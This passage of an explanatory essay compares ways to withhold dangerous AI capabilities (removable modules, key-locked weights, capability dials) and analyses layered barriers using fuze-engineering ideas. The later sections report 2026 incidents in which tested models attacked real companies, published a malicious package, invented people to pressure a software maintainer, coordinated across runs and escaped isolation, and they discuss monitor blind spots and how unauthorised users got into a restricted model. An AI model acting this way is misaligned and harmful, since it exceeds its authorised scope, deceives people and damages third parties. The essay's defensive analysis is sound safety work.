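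The add-on, like filtering, depends on good labels. To test this, the researchers hid the labels of half the training data from a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the add-on had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so their cores learned whatever it contained. GRAM switched on and trained every module for unlabelled text. On the removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 and the other two methods each scored 0.85. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption probably explains this result, though the team has not confirmed it.

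This is the best argument for GRAM, since real training data never comes with complete labels. But the researchers hid labels at random, and real labeling errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier tends to miss unusual cases, such as a dangerous passage in an article about something else, and a module may absorb those passages least well.

### Larger models

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM stayed close to filtering each time. As the models grew, both methods left performance on the removed subjects further below the baseline, and the recovery attempt restored less of it. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from any text, while a large one also learns the subject itself, which the core can't learn from other text.

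The trend is encouraging, but the evidence for the two largest model sizes is thin because each had only one run. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which the team attributes to a change in its training procedure.

A more serious qualification is that the scores are relative to a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without its virology module may therefore know more virology than a small model that has one. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can still do, which a falling compute ratio doesn't measure.

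### Capabilities that overlap

Some dual-use skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly. Anthropic calls this the deeper open problem.

Virology is relatively well suited to filtering because much of it consists of specific facts from specialised papers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents. It appears to work much less well against tendencies such as abusive language, which don't depend on particular facts.

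Hacking seems to lie somewhere between the two. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, and its score measures how well the model predicts such papers, which is a different skill from breaking into a computer. If hacking skill comes from a general understanding of software, as Anthropic believes of Mythos Preview, deleting the module would probably leave most of that skill in place. Claude Opus 5 improved at hacking without direct training, which also suggests this. ITPro reports that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" such capabilities in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. That model was less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also weaker in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much those efforts reduced its hacking skill.

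If a developer can't separate hacking from programming, the module has to include a good deal of the model's programming ability, which the public version then loses. The result would be much like restricting the whole model, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

### What the tests leave open

The largest GRAM model is far smaller than frontier models. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The results also measure how well the models predict text, which usually correlates with practical skill but is not the same thing.

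After learning from text, a commercial model is trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody yet knows whether this later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. The separation might weaken if, for instance, the model practises a sensitive skill while its core can still change. Roland and colleagues list the effect of later training as an open question, and O'Brien's team also left out instruction training.

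The recovery test simulated a weak opponent, using about half a million tokens for each removed subject. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as many. The GRAM team expects that an opponent with far more data or computing power could restore part of the capability, as they could with a filtered model. The results so far support the claim that, against an opponent with few resources, GRAM resists recovery about as well as filtering does.

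### How far the module resembles a detonator

Of the components developed in AI research, a GRAM module comes closest to a detonator that can be stored in another building. In the main experiment, each module had about 49 million weights, roughly 6 percent of the baseline model. Once the developer deletes a module, the capability stays out without a classifier or guard having to keep working, just as a shell without a detonator stays safe without power. A developer could also publish the core and keep the modules private, and retraining would then be the main way to get the capability back.

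A hosted service might lose much of this advantage. The obvious way to run GRAM is to keep all the modules on the same computers and switch them on or off for each customer. Only a software setting would then keep a module out of use, and an intruder who copied the server's files would get every module. To have real separation, the developer would need to store the modules elsewhere and load them only for approved customers. Those customers would have to wait for the modules to load, as bomber crews once waited for the capsule.

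The two also differ in what remains after removal. A main charge does not grow a new detonator when it is made larger. A model without its module, however, still has whatever the core learned from general text and from the sensitive text that reached it, and a more capable core may be able to work out some of the rest. A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still help once models can rediscover missing knowledge or read it in a user's documents. The reply was that it would, because supplying the knowledge that way takes much more computing and the developer of a hosted model can watch for it. Both points are reasonable, but computing tends to get cheaper, and the second point brings back the need to monitor how the model is used.

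## Can a lock inside the weights do the work of separation?

A developer who removes a module from a model has to store it and deliver it to every approved user. Other researchers leave the whole capability in the model and try to make it unusable without authorisation. One reason is that clean separation is difficult. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" without degrading the model, although the module experiments came closer than that suggests.

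An early version of such a lock was a password in the prompt, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden capability without the password.

### A key that rearranges the weights

In June 2026 a group mostly from Mila and McGill University in Canada moved the lock from the prompt into the weights. Their paper, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), describes Tiered Language Models. The developer publishes one file of weights, which behaves like an ordinary model when run unchanged. Authorised users also have a secret key, a list of positions in the file whose contents should be swapped. Applying the key moves about 5 percent of the weights without altering their values, and gives the model abilities that the public arrangement lacks.

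Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another, and neurons, which process the result. The key swaps whole heads with heads in other layers, and neurons with neurons in other layers. A head or neuron that has moved receives different inputs and sends its output to different parts of the model, so its contribution to the answer changes.

Swapping units in a finished model ruins it, as the team confirmed on a model with 8 billion weights, so they train both arrangements from the start on the same public text. Errors from the keyed arrangement can update any weight, but errors from the public arrangement can update only the 95 percent that stay in place. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely mostly on those weights, which leaves the movable ones free to hold private material later.

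In the second stage, the team freezes the fixed weights and trains the movable ones on the private material, using the keyed arrangement. The public model contains the same movable weights in other positions, so this training could disturb it. To limit the damage, the training minimises

error on the private material + β × change in the public model's behaviour.

The team set β, the weight on the second term, to 0.1. A higher value protects the public model better but lets the keyed arrangement learn less.

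### What the key unlocked

The team built models with 180 million and 650 million weights and used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They trained the larger model's keyed arrangement on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement got steadily better at predicting Spanish text, while the public arrangement did not improve, and neither got worse at English. In another experiment, the keyed arrangement learned to follow instructions and the public one did not.

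The clearest test used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The smaller model received three of these facts about a person and had to supply the fourth. It recalled all 400 biographies perfectly with the key and none without it.

Training both arrangements at every step, as in the main experiments, roughly doubles the computation. In separate runs with the smaller model, the team trained the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20, which added about 5 percent to the computation and worked nearly as well. The public model also needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same performance.

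Another model had three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish. Its tiers are cumulative, so a user cleared for Spanish also gets German and Turkish. This suits an organisation with ranks of clearance better than one with specialists, because a virologist cleared for the top tier would also get everything in the tiers below. By contrast, GRAM's removable modules can be switched on in any combination.

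### How strong is the lock?

El Feghali and colleagues tested the lock on the biographies in three ways. They first fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. After 100 passes, it still could not answer correctly about any of the others, just like a model that had never stored them. This is an improvement on passwords, since training a password-locked model on part of the hidden material tends to release the rest.

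However, the public arrangement learned the first half of the biographies about as fast as the other models did. The lock therefore protects what the weights already hold, but doesn't stop anyone from teaching the public model the same thing from another source. Most dangerous skills probably fall somewhere between an invented person's salary, which has no other source, and Spanish, which can be taught from the books in any library.

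In the second test, the team applied random portions of the key, with 100 different selections at each size. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the portion exceeded 90 percent. This matters because a key is much easier to find if an attacker can tell when part of a guess is right. A thief opening a safe with three dials of 100 numbers each faces a million combinations if he must get all three right at once, but he needs at most 300 tries if each dial clicks at the right number.

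Third, the team looked for traces of the private training in the published weights. They could identify some of the weights that the key moves, but not where the key moves them. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might use these traces.

The key is too long to guess. Even for the smaller model, it is about 5.85 kibibytes, or roughly 48,000 bits, while a strong modern encryption key has 256. But a large number of possible keys doesn't by itself make a lock strong. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers in puzzle magazines. Cryptographers trust modern encryption because experts have spent decades looking for shortcuts without finding a practical one.

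If the private arrangement were unusable without the key, publishing a locked model would be about as safe as publishing a core and withholding the module. The case for the lock therefore depends on how hard it is to break, and three tests by its designers are thin evidence of that. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no cryptographic proof, tested only a few kinds of attack, and don't know whether larger models would leak in new ways. They also couldn't test truly sensitive skills, because the models they used are too small to have them.

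They argue for publishing everything except the key because a developer who withholds a module also prevents outside researchers from studying it, which they think goes against the spirit of open science. That is a fair point about research, but publishing the locked model is less safe. Armed forces guard even their locked nuclear weapons, whereas anyone could download a locked model and try to unlock it in private for as long as they liked.

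### Settings inside a hosted model

A developer who keeps the weights can restrict a model without giving anyone a key. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) starts from least privilege, a computer security rule that each request should get only the access it needs. In its design, one part of the service collects information about the request and the user, another chooses a setting, and a third runs the model at that setting.

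The setting controls how much the model can compute. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of weights. The team rewrote some of these tables as sums of simpler pieces in a fixed order:

W(g) = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_g.

W is the table that the model uses, the Ps are the pieces, and g is the setting. At the highest setting, the model uses every piece and works at full strength. A lower setting leaves out the last pieces, so the model can't do some computations for that request, but the next user can still have the full model. Extra training keeps the model usable at every setting.

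The researchers asked a model with about a billion weights whether the brackets in a string matched. As they lowered the setting, the model failed on the hard problems first and still solved the easy ones. In a smaller model, turning down selected layers reduced its scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving its scores in other subjects.

Some of their policies start at a low setting and raise it whenever the model seems unsure of its answer, so the model uses no more capability than an easy question requires. But a hard question about viruses would also make the model unsure and raise the setting, so a developer using such a policy for safety would need to cap the setting for each user. Rauba and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety by itself, because clever prompts or further training may recover the capabilities it suppresses.

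In September 2026 Vanagas and colleagues extended this method to many users with different permissions, an approach they call capability-gated deployment. Their main model had 84 dials with ten levels each, or 10⁸⁴ possible combinations. A search finds a level for every dial for each user, and the service applies that profile when the user logs in.

The profiles were weak. The team searched for them using half of a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then tested them on the other half. The unrestricted model scored 40.1 percentage points above guessing in biology, and the biology profile lowered that by 3.8. In chemistry it scored 22.8 points above guessing, and the chemistry profile lowered that by 5.3, although it had seemed to remove 16 points on the questions used in the search. The cybersecurity profile didn't lower accuracy at all. Measurements of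 the model's internal state suggested that the profiles mostly removed knowledge instead of hiding it, but there was little removal to measure.

The cybersecurity result is not good evidence that hacking knowledge is unusually hard to isolate. The model could answer fewer cybersecurity questions to begin with, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. When the team compared only questions the model could originally answer, cybersecurity knowledge was about as easy to suppress as biology knowledge.

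### Two restrictions, or two users

The same project also addresses how restrictions combine. If a user has permission for neither virology nor chemistry, the service sets each dial to the lower of the two profiles' levels. Whatever either profile removes should then stay removed.

Two users can pool their answers. If one has permission for chemistry and the other for virology, together they have both subjects, and no setting can stop them from talking to each other. Separate modules have the same problem. Pooling could also help two users who both lack permission for virology, if their profiles turn down different dials. Each profile might spoil a different half of the virology answers, so the pair could get more right than either user could alone. To guard against this, the developer has to check that virology is still missing when every dial is at the higher of the two users' levels.

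| | One user with two restrictions | Two users who pool their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do forbidden subjects stay out of reach? | Approximately | Not necessarily |
| Does permitted work still go well? | Not necessarily | Yes |

Vanagas and colleagues proved that security survives added restrictions if turning a dial down never improves the model's answers. But when they turned down a single dial, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. Still, on the questions held back from the search, no combination of profiles restored more than 2.4 points of what a single profile had removed, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. The team therefore says that security "approximately" composes.

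Two restrictions together can reduce a model's usefulness by more than the sum of their separate effects, because a model can lose some confidence in a correct answer without changing the answer. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 10 points, and each restriction reduces that lead by 6. With either restriction alone, the right answer still leads by 4, so accuracy doesn't change. With both, it trails by 2, and the model gets the question wrong. If every question were like this one, two restrictions that each seemed harmless in an accuracy test would together reduce the score to zero.

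The team saw a milder case in a second model. No single profile changed the model's score on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by about 17.

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, ran into a similar problem with a system for selling features such as mathematics or summarising separately. For each feature, they trained a small add-on that makes the model refuse to use that feature, and they attached the add-ons for whatever a customer had not paid for. When they combined several add-ons by existing methods, the model refused everything and repeated "Sorry". They solved this by limiting the combined add-ons to the strength of the strongest one. The features a customer had paid for then lost less than 7 percent of their performance.

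Developers can therefore fix some bad combinations, but they have to find them first. Testing restrictions one at a time doesn't show how much harm a combination will do, and 20 restrictions can form more than a million combinations. A service would probably have to offer a limited number of tested profiles, even if its software could produce any profile on request.

The results on capability-gated deployment also assume that users never hold the weights. Users send questions and read the answers, and the service decides which profile applies. Someone who copied the files from the server would have the full model, because the highest setting uses every weight. For the same reason, these systems are not fail-safe by default. If the software that applies a profile or attaches a refusal add-on stopped working, the user might get an unrestricted model, unless the service refused to answer without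 that software. A tiered model fails more safely, because a user who loses the key has only the public version.

### How a key differs from a detonator

Like a detonator, a key is a small part that something larger needs in order to work. When a detonator is stolen, its owner can see that it is missing, and anyone who discovers such a loss must report it within 24 hours, according to ATF's *Report Explosives Theft or Loss*. A thief can copy a key, like the weights themselves, and leave the original in place. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key to a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kibibytes, small enough to email. A detonator is also destroyed when it is used, whereas one copy of the key would unlock every downloaded copy of that model.

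Nor can the developer recall it. In *Wikileaking a Cryptography Lesson*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze explains the problem using an accident at WikiLeaks, which had given a Guardian journalist the passphrase to an encrypted file of American diplomatic cables. The journalist apparently thought the passphrase was temporary, and it appeared in a book in 2011. Blaze points out that an old login password is useless once its owner has changed it, but an old decryption key still opens every copy of the file it was made for. Copies of the cables were already on other websites. Computer Weekly reports court testimony that WikiLeaks could not have changed the passphrase on them. People used the passphrase to read the cables only after a German newspaper revealed that it was public.

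The key to a tiered model is of the second kind. A developer could publish a new model with a new key, but the old key would still unlock the old model on every computer that had a copy. Permissions in a hosted service work more like a login. He and colleagues avoided passwords, which customers can share, and tied each permission to an account that the provider can change. They could do this only because the provider runs the model.

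The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who hold the key and the time they hold it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 organisations have the key to a published model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent in the first year and 39 percent over ten years. The danger may fall if better public models make the locked skill common, but the developer can't reduce it by withdrawing the key.

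Dividing the key between two people would help protect it in storage. In a classic computer security paper, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single breach of trust can open them (quoted in Shostack + Friends, 2005). The test with incomplete keys suggests that half of a tiered model's key would be almost useless. But authorised users who want to run the model on their own computers need the whole key there, just as a blasting crew needs the detonators and the explosive at the same site. Unlike the detonators, which are used up in the blast, the key remains on the computer after the work is finished.

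A removable module is also information, so an insider could copy it just as silently. But until the module leaks, an outsider who downloads only the core doesn't have the restricted knowledge, whereas someone who downloads a tiered model already has it and only needs to find a way to use it.

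## Do the barriers around a restricted model fail independently?

Companies that restrict powerful models today mostly rely on several ordinary barriers. They vet users, train the model to refuse, screen its traffic, monitor what it does and isolate the computers on which they test it. A fuze designer would accept these barriers only if no single fault could defeat them all. During 2026, AI developers and a government testing body disclosed enough failures of their own barriers that those barriers can be checked against this rule.

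### A contractor's access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They reportedly gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

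Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment.

Only press reports explain how the group got in. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's practices leaked from another firm. On 23 April, Fortune reported that the group still had access.

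If that account is right, one person's legitimate access was enough to get past Project Glasswing's main barrier, the choice of trustworthy organisations. The secrecy of the model's location was hardly a second barrier, because an unrelated leak had already weakened it. Monitoring could have been independent of both, but it had not ended the access after two weeks. None of these reports mentions a barrier that kept the group from attacking somebody, and its members apparently chose not to. Hosting probably limited the damage, because the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, and Anthropic can shut out users it identifies.

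### A false statement about the surroundings

Developers measure a model's hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic switches off its cybersecurity classifiers for these tests to see what the model can do without them, and relies instead on keeping the test network separate from the internet.

In July Anthropic discovered that some of these networks had been open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach real systems. A fourth incident came to light in August. In September Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts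 had found no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs and four models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

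With the classifiers off and nobody watching live, the only remaining barriers were the isolated network and the model's own judgement. The misunderstanding defeated the network isolation and also made the model's instructions false, which weakened its judgement. The two barriers therefore did not fail independently, although they might have looked independent on a fault tree.

Launch acceleration acts directly on a fuze's mechanism, so a mistake in the paperwork describing its surroundings can't release the lock. The models also had direct evidence of their surroundings, but it had little effect on them. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's actions came with written reasoning that clearly identified the systems as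 real.

Recognising its surroundings would not have been enough to stop the model, either. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model settled on its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. In a fuze, the part that senses the launch also works the lock, whereas a model can note the danger in its reasoning and continue.

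Instructions also became less effective as the model worked. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since.

In July Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded instead that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Both explanations seem partly right. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but a second barrier matters only when the first has failed, and here the second barrier, the models' values, mostly failed too.

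Nobody noticed the four incidents at the time. The earliest dated from January, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. The records needed to discover the attacks had existed for months before anyone examined them properly.

### Barriers switched off on purpose

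The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. To find out what a capable attacker could achieve, AISI deliberately removed two barriers by giving the models open internet access and switching off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

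In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agents' activity ran from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

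The agents ran in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the rest of AISI's systems. They stayed inside it, but none tried to break out, so the incident is poor evidence of the sandbox's strength.

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, but an engineer couldn't treat that as a failure rate. An engineer who test-fires 122 detonators can assume that one firing doesn't affect the next, and that assumption doesn't hold for these runs.

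AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A munition's safety assessment normally stays valid until the design changes, but here the models became more capable while the barriers around them stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts its own incidents, where internet access was accidental, with AISI's, where it was intended. But faulty instructions played a part at AISI too. In a number of runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the attacks, because in some runs an agent acted the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The testers also hadn't told the agents to avoid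 deceiving people, because it had not been clear before that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI could not yet say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search also began in a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that four other services were also victims. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging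 Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

| Barrier | Tests built by Irregular | AISI's test | OpenAI's July tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Missing by mistake | Left out on purpose | Defeated by the models |
| Safeguards against misuse | Off on purpose | Off on purpose | Reduced on purpose |
| The model's own restraint | Failed in seven known runs | Failed in 10 of 122 runs | Failed |
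| Monitoring | Found the attacks up to months later | Raised the alarm after about three days | Missed the attack, according to California |

All three organisations weakened the second barrier because a test with the safeguards on doesn't measure what the model can do. Anthropic accepts that weakening it is safe only if the test is properly contained. At Irregular, isolation was therefore the only barrier that did not depend on the model, and one configuration error removed it. The fuze standard forbids this kind of single-point failure before arming begins.

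### What OpenAI added

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In its research systems, it stopped frontier models from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time, monitoring worked when the restriction on internet access failed.

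OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the measures now in force. They don't all add an independent barrier.

Training without live internet access comes closest to an independent barrier. If there is no connection, the barrier holds regardless of what the model believes or whether a monitor is paying attention. But people and software have to keep the model disconnected, and September's incident began with an error in that kind of work. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI doesn't claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

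OpenAI also has teams of its models try to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs on them), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Such testing can reveal that two barriers share a weakness before a model under training exploits it, but it is not itself a barrier. Its main limitation is probably that related models may overlook the same weaknesses.

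OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model examines the working model's reasoning and actions and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the server checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay arises because servers store permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject all such requests, so the design is fail-safe in the fuze engineer's sense.

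However, Control Room can act only after an alert from the monitors, so the two form a single barrier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitors detect 80 percent of dangerous jobs and the halt works 99.9 percent of the time. Together they stop 79.92 percent of dangerous jobs. A perfect halt would raise that to 80 percent, while monitors that detected 90 percent would raise it to 89.91 percent.

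Detecting an attack early matters more than halting the model quickly. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to zero would achieve very little compared with noticing the attack on the first day. A halt also can't withdraw what the model has already sent out, so Mythos 5's package would have stayed on PyPI until somebody removed it.

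Two smaller rules may be more useful than the fast halt. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a job stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so uncertainty no longer allows the model to keep running. If a model reaches the internet, the system also pauses the work automatically. This second rule responds to the connection itself rather than to anyone's account of it, much as a fuze responds to acceleration.

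### Why the failure rates do not multiply

For any two barriers,

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails once the first has failed.

Engineers can multiply two barriers' failure rates to get the chance that both fail only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 task in 100, and in trials its monitor misses 1 harmful act in 10. Multiplying gives 1 undetected harmful act in 1,000 tasks. But if the reasoning that leads the model to act also causes the monitor to classify the act as harmless, the monitor might miss 9 in 10 actual harmful acts. The rate is then 9 in 1,000, although both original measurements were correct.

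Something similar happened when Anthropic ran new monitors over its old incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The Army's fuze reviewers would call such a monitor a "lock on a lock" rather than an independent barrier.

Repeating a check doesn't make it independent either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested a monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught 8 attacks in every trial, 12 in only some, and 20 in none, so its average detection rate was between 23 and 47 percent. Even at 23 percent, ten independent trials would have left only about 3 attacks (40 × 0.77¹⁰) undetected. The monitor missed 20 in all ten trials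 because it had the same blind spots each time.

Those attacks were designed for a test. A real attacker who knew which 20 always got through would use only those, so the average rate would not predict how often that attacker succeeded. Barriers against people can also fail suddenly, because a software barrier that works one day may be useless the next if someone finds a flaw in it. METR, a non-profit research group, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has patched only some of them.

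A capable model has some of the attacker's advantages even if it isn't trying to do harm. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, and when one way of registering an account failed, it tried others until one worked. A model can also act on the barriers themselves, as AISI's agent did when it put pressure on a human reviewer. Copies of a model share the same weights, so ten of them checking each other are not ten independent barriers, because they can all fail in the same way. Fuze analysts are wary of identical logic devices for the same reason.

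People and suppliers can be common causes too. One partner built all the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Lieu's office, Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and also blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. Credentials may be the worst common cause, because an administrator may be able to change the isolation, the logs and the alarms all at once. California alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical company systems.

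### How much the layers helped

Barriers that share causes of failure can still reduce risk. The last term in the formula above is at most 1, so joint failure can't be more likely than failure of the first barrier alone, and it is less likely whenever the term is below 1. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, and that a separate set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions in the company's coding product, would have blocked two. New monitors that can intervene live also caught the behaviour reliably.

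OpenAI has similar evidence from ordinary work inside the company. In July its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that had misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of the cases. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. These replays, like Anthropic's, probably overstate how well the monitors work, because the developers already knew what had gone wrong when they built the monitors.

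Most of the known harm was limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security firms examining new software in closed environments. PyPI's own systems removed the package in about an hour. But Opus 4.7 copied users' data in bulk and deleted records. California's complaint, which no court has tested yet, also describes attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information.

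Outsiders prevented much of the damage. PyPI and a suspicious maintainer stopped the PyPI package and the false identities, which the developers' own barriers had not stopped. These outsiders are good barriers because, unlike a second classifier, they are independent of the AI companies. But a developer can't include them in its safety calculation because it doesn't control them or know how often they fail.

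A second barrier doesn't help if people remove the first because they trust the second. Anthropic and its partner ran models without classifiers because they trusted the isolation, which nobody had checked carefully. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, and AISI will require its testers to justify internet access. AISI also advises that containment shouldn't depend on the model complying with it. Under the fuze standard's rule, a test with the classifiers off would then need at least two other barriers, each able to hold when the model's judgement fails.

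## What remains of staged release once a model can be copied?

Vetting, classifiers and monitoring protect a model only on the computers where its developer runs them. Staged release therefore depends on a dangerous part staying where its owner put it until somebody carries it away, an assumption that munitions engineers rarely need to state.

### What a storehouse assumes

Keeping detonators in a separate storehouse works because they are physical objects. The supply is limited, and making more takes materials, equipment and skilled work. Stolen detonators are missing from the shelf, so a count reveals the theft. If the police recover or destroy them, the danger from that theft is over.

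A leaked model is harder to contain than a batch of stolen detonators because anyone who has the file can copy it. If thieves take 100 detonators and the police recover 99, the thieves can set off only one explosion. If a developer traced and deleted 99 of 100 leaked copies of a model, whoever had the last one could replace the other 99 the same day. Explosives also deteriorate, whereas a model file saved in 2026 should still run in 2036.

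A restricted capability can reach outsiders in four ways. Someone can steal or leak the weights, the developer can publish them, a competitor can train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or a competitor can develop the same capability independently. Even perfect security around the weights would not prevent the last two, because neither requires a copy of the model.

### Theft and leaks

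In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers it approved case by case. This staged release ended about a week later, when somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The staged release of GPT-2 had lasted nine months. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest LLaMA model running on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

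Meta had vetted people and then given them the weights, which could leak from any of them. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral also leaked one of its models. The access programmes of 2026 avoid this weakness by hosting the models instead of handing out the weights. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly gained use of the model but not its weights.

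A hosted model's weights can still leak through the developer's staff and servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defines five levels of protection, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic tightened its protection in May 2025 but did not require the new standard to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Those are probably the attackers best able to steal a frontier model, so the standard did more to reduce the number of possible thieves than to stop the most dangerous ones.

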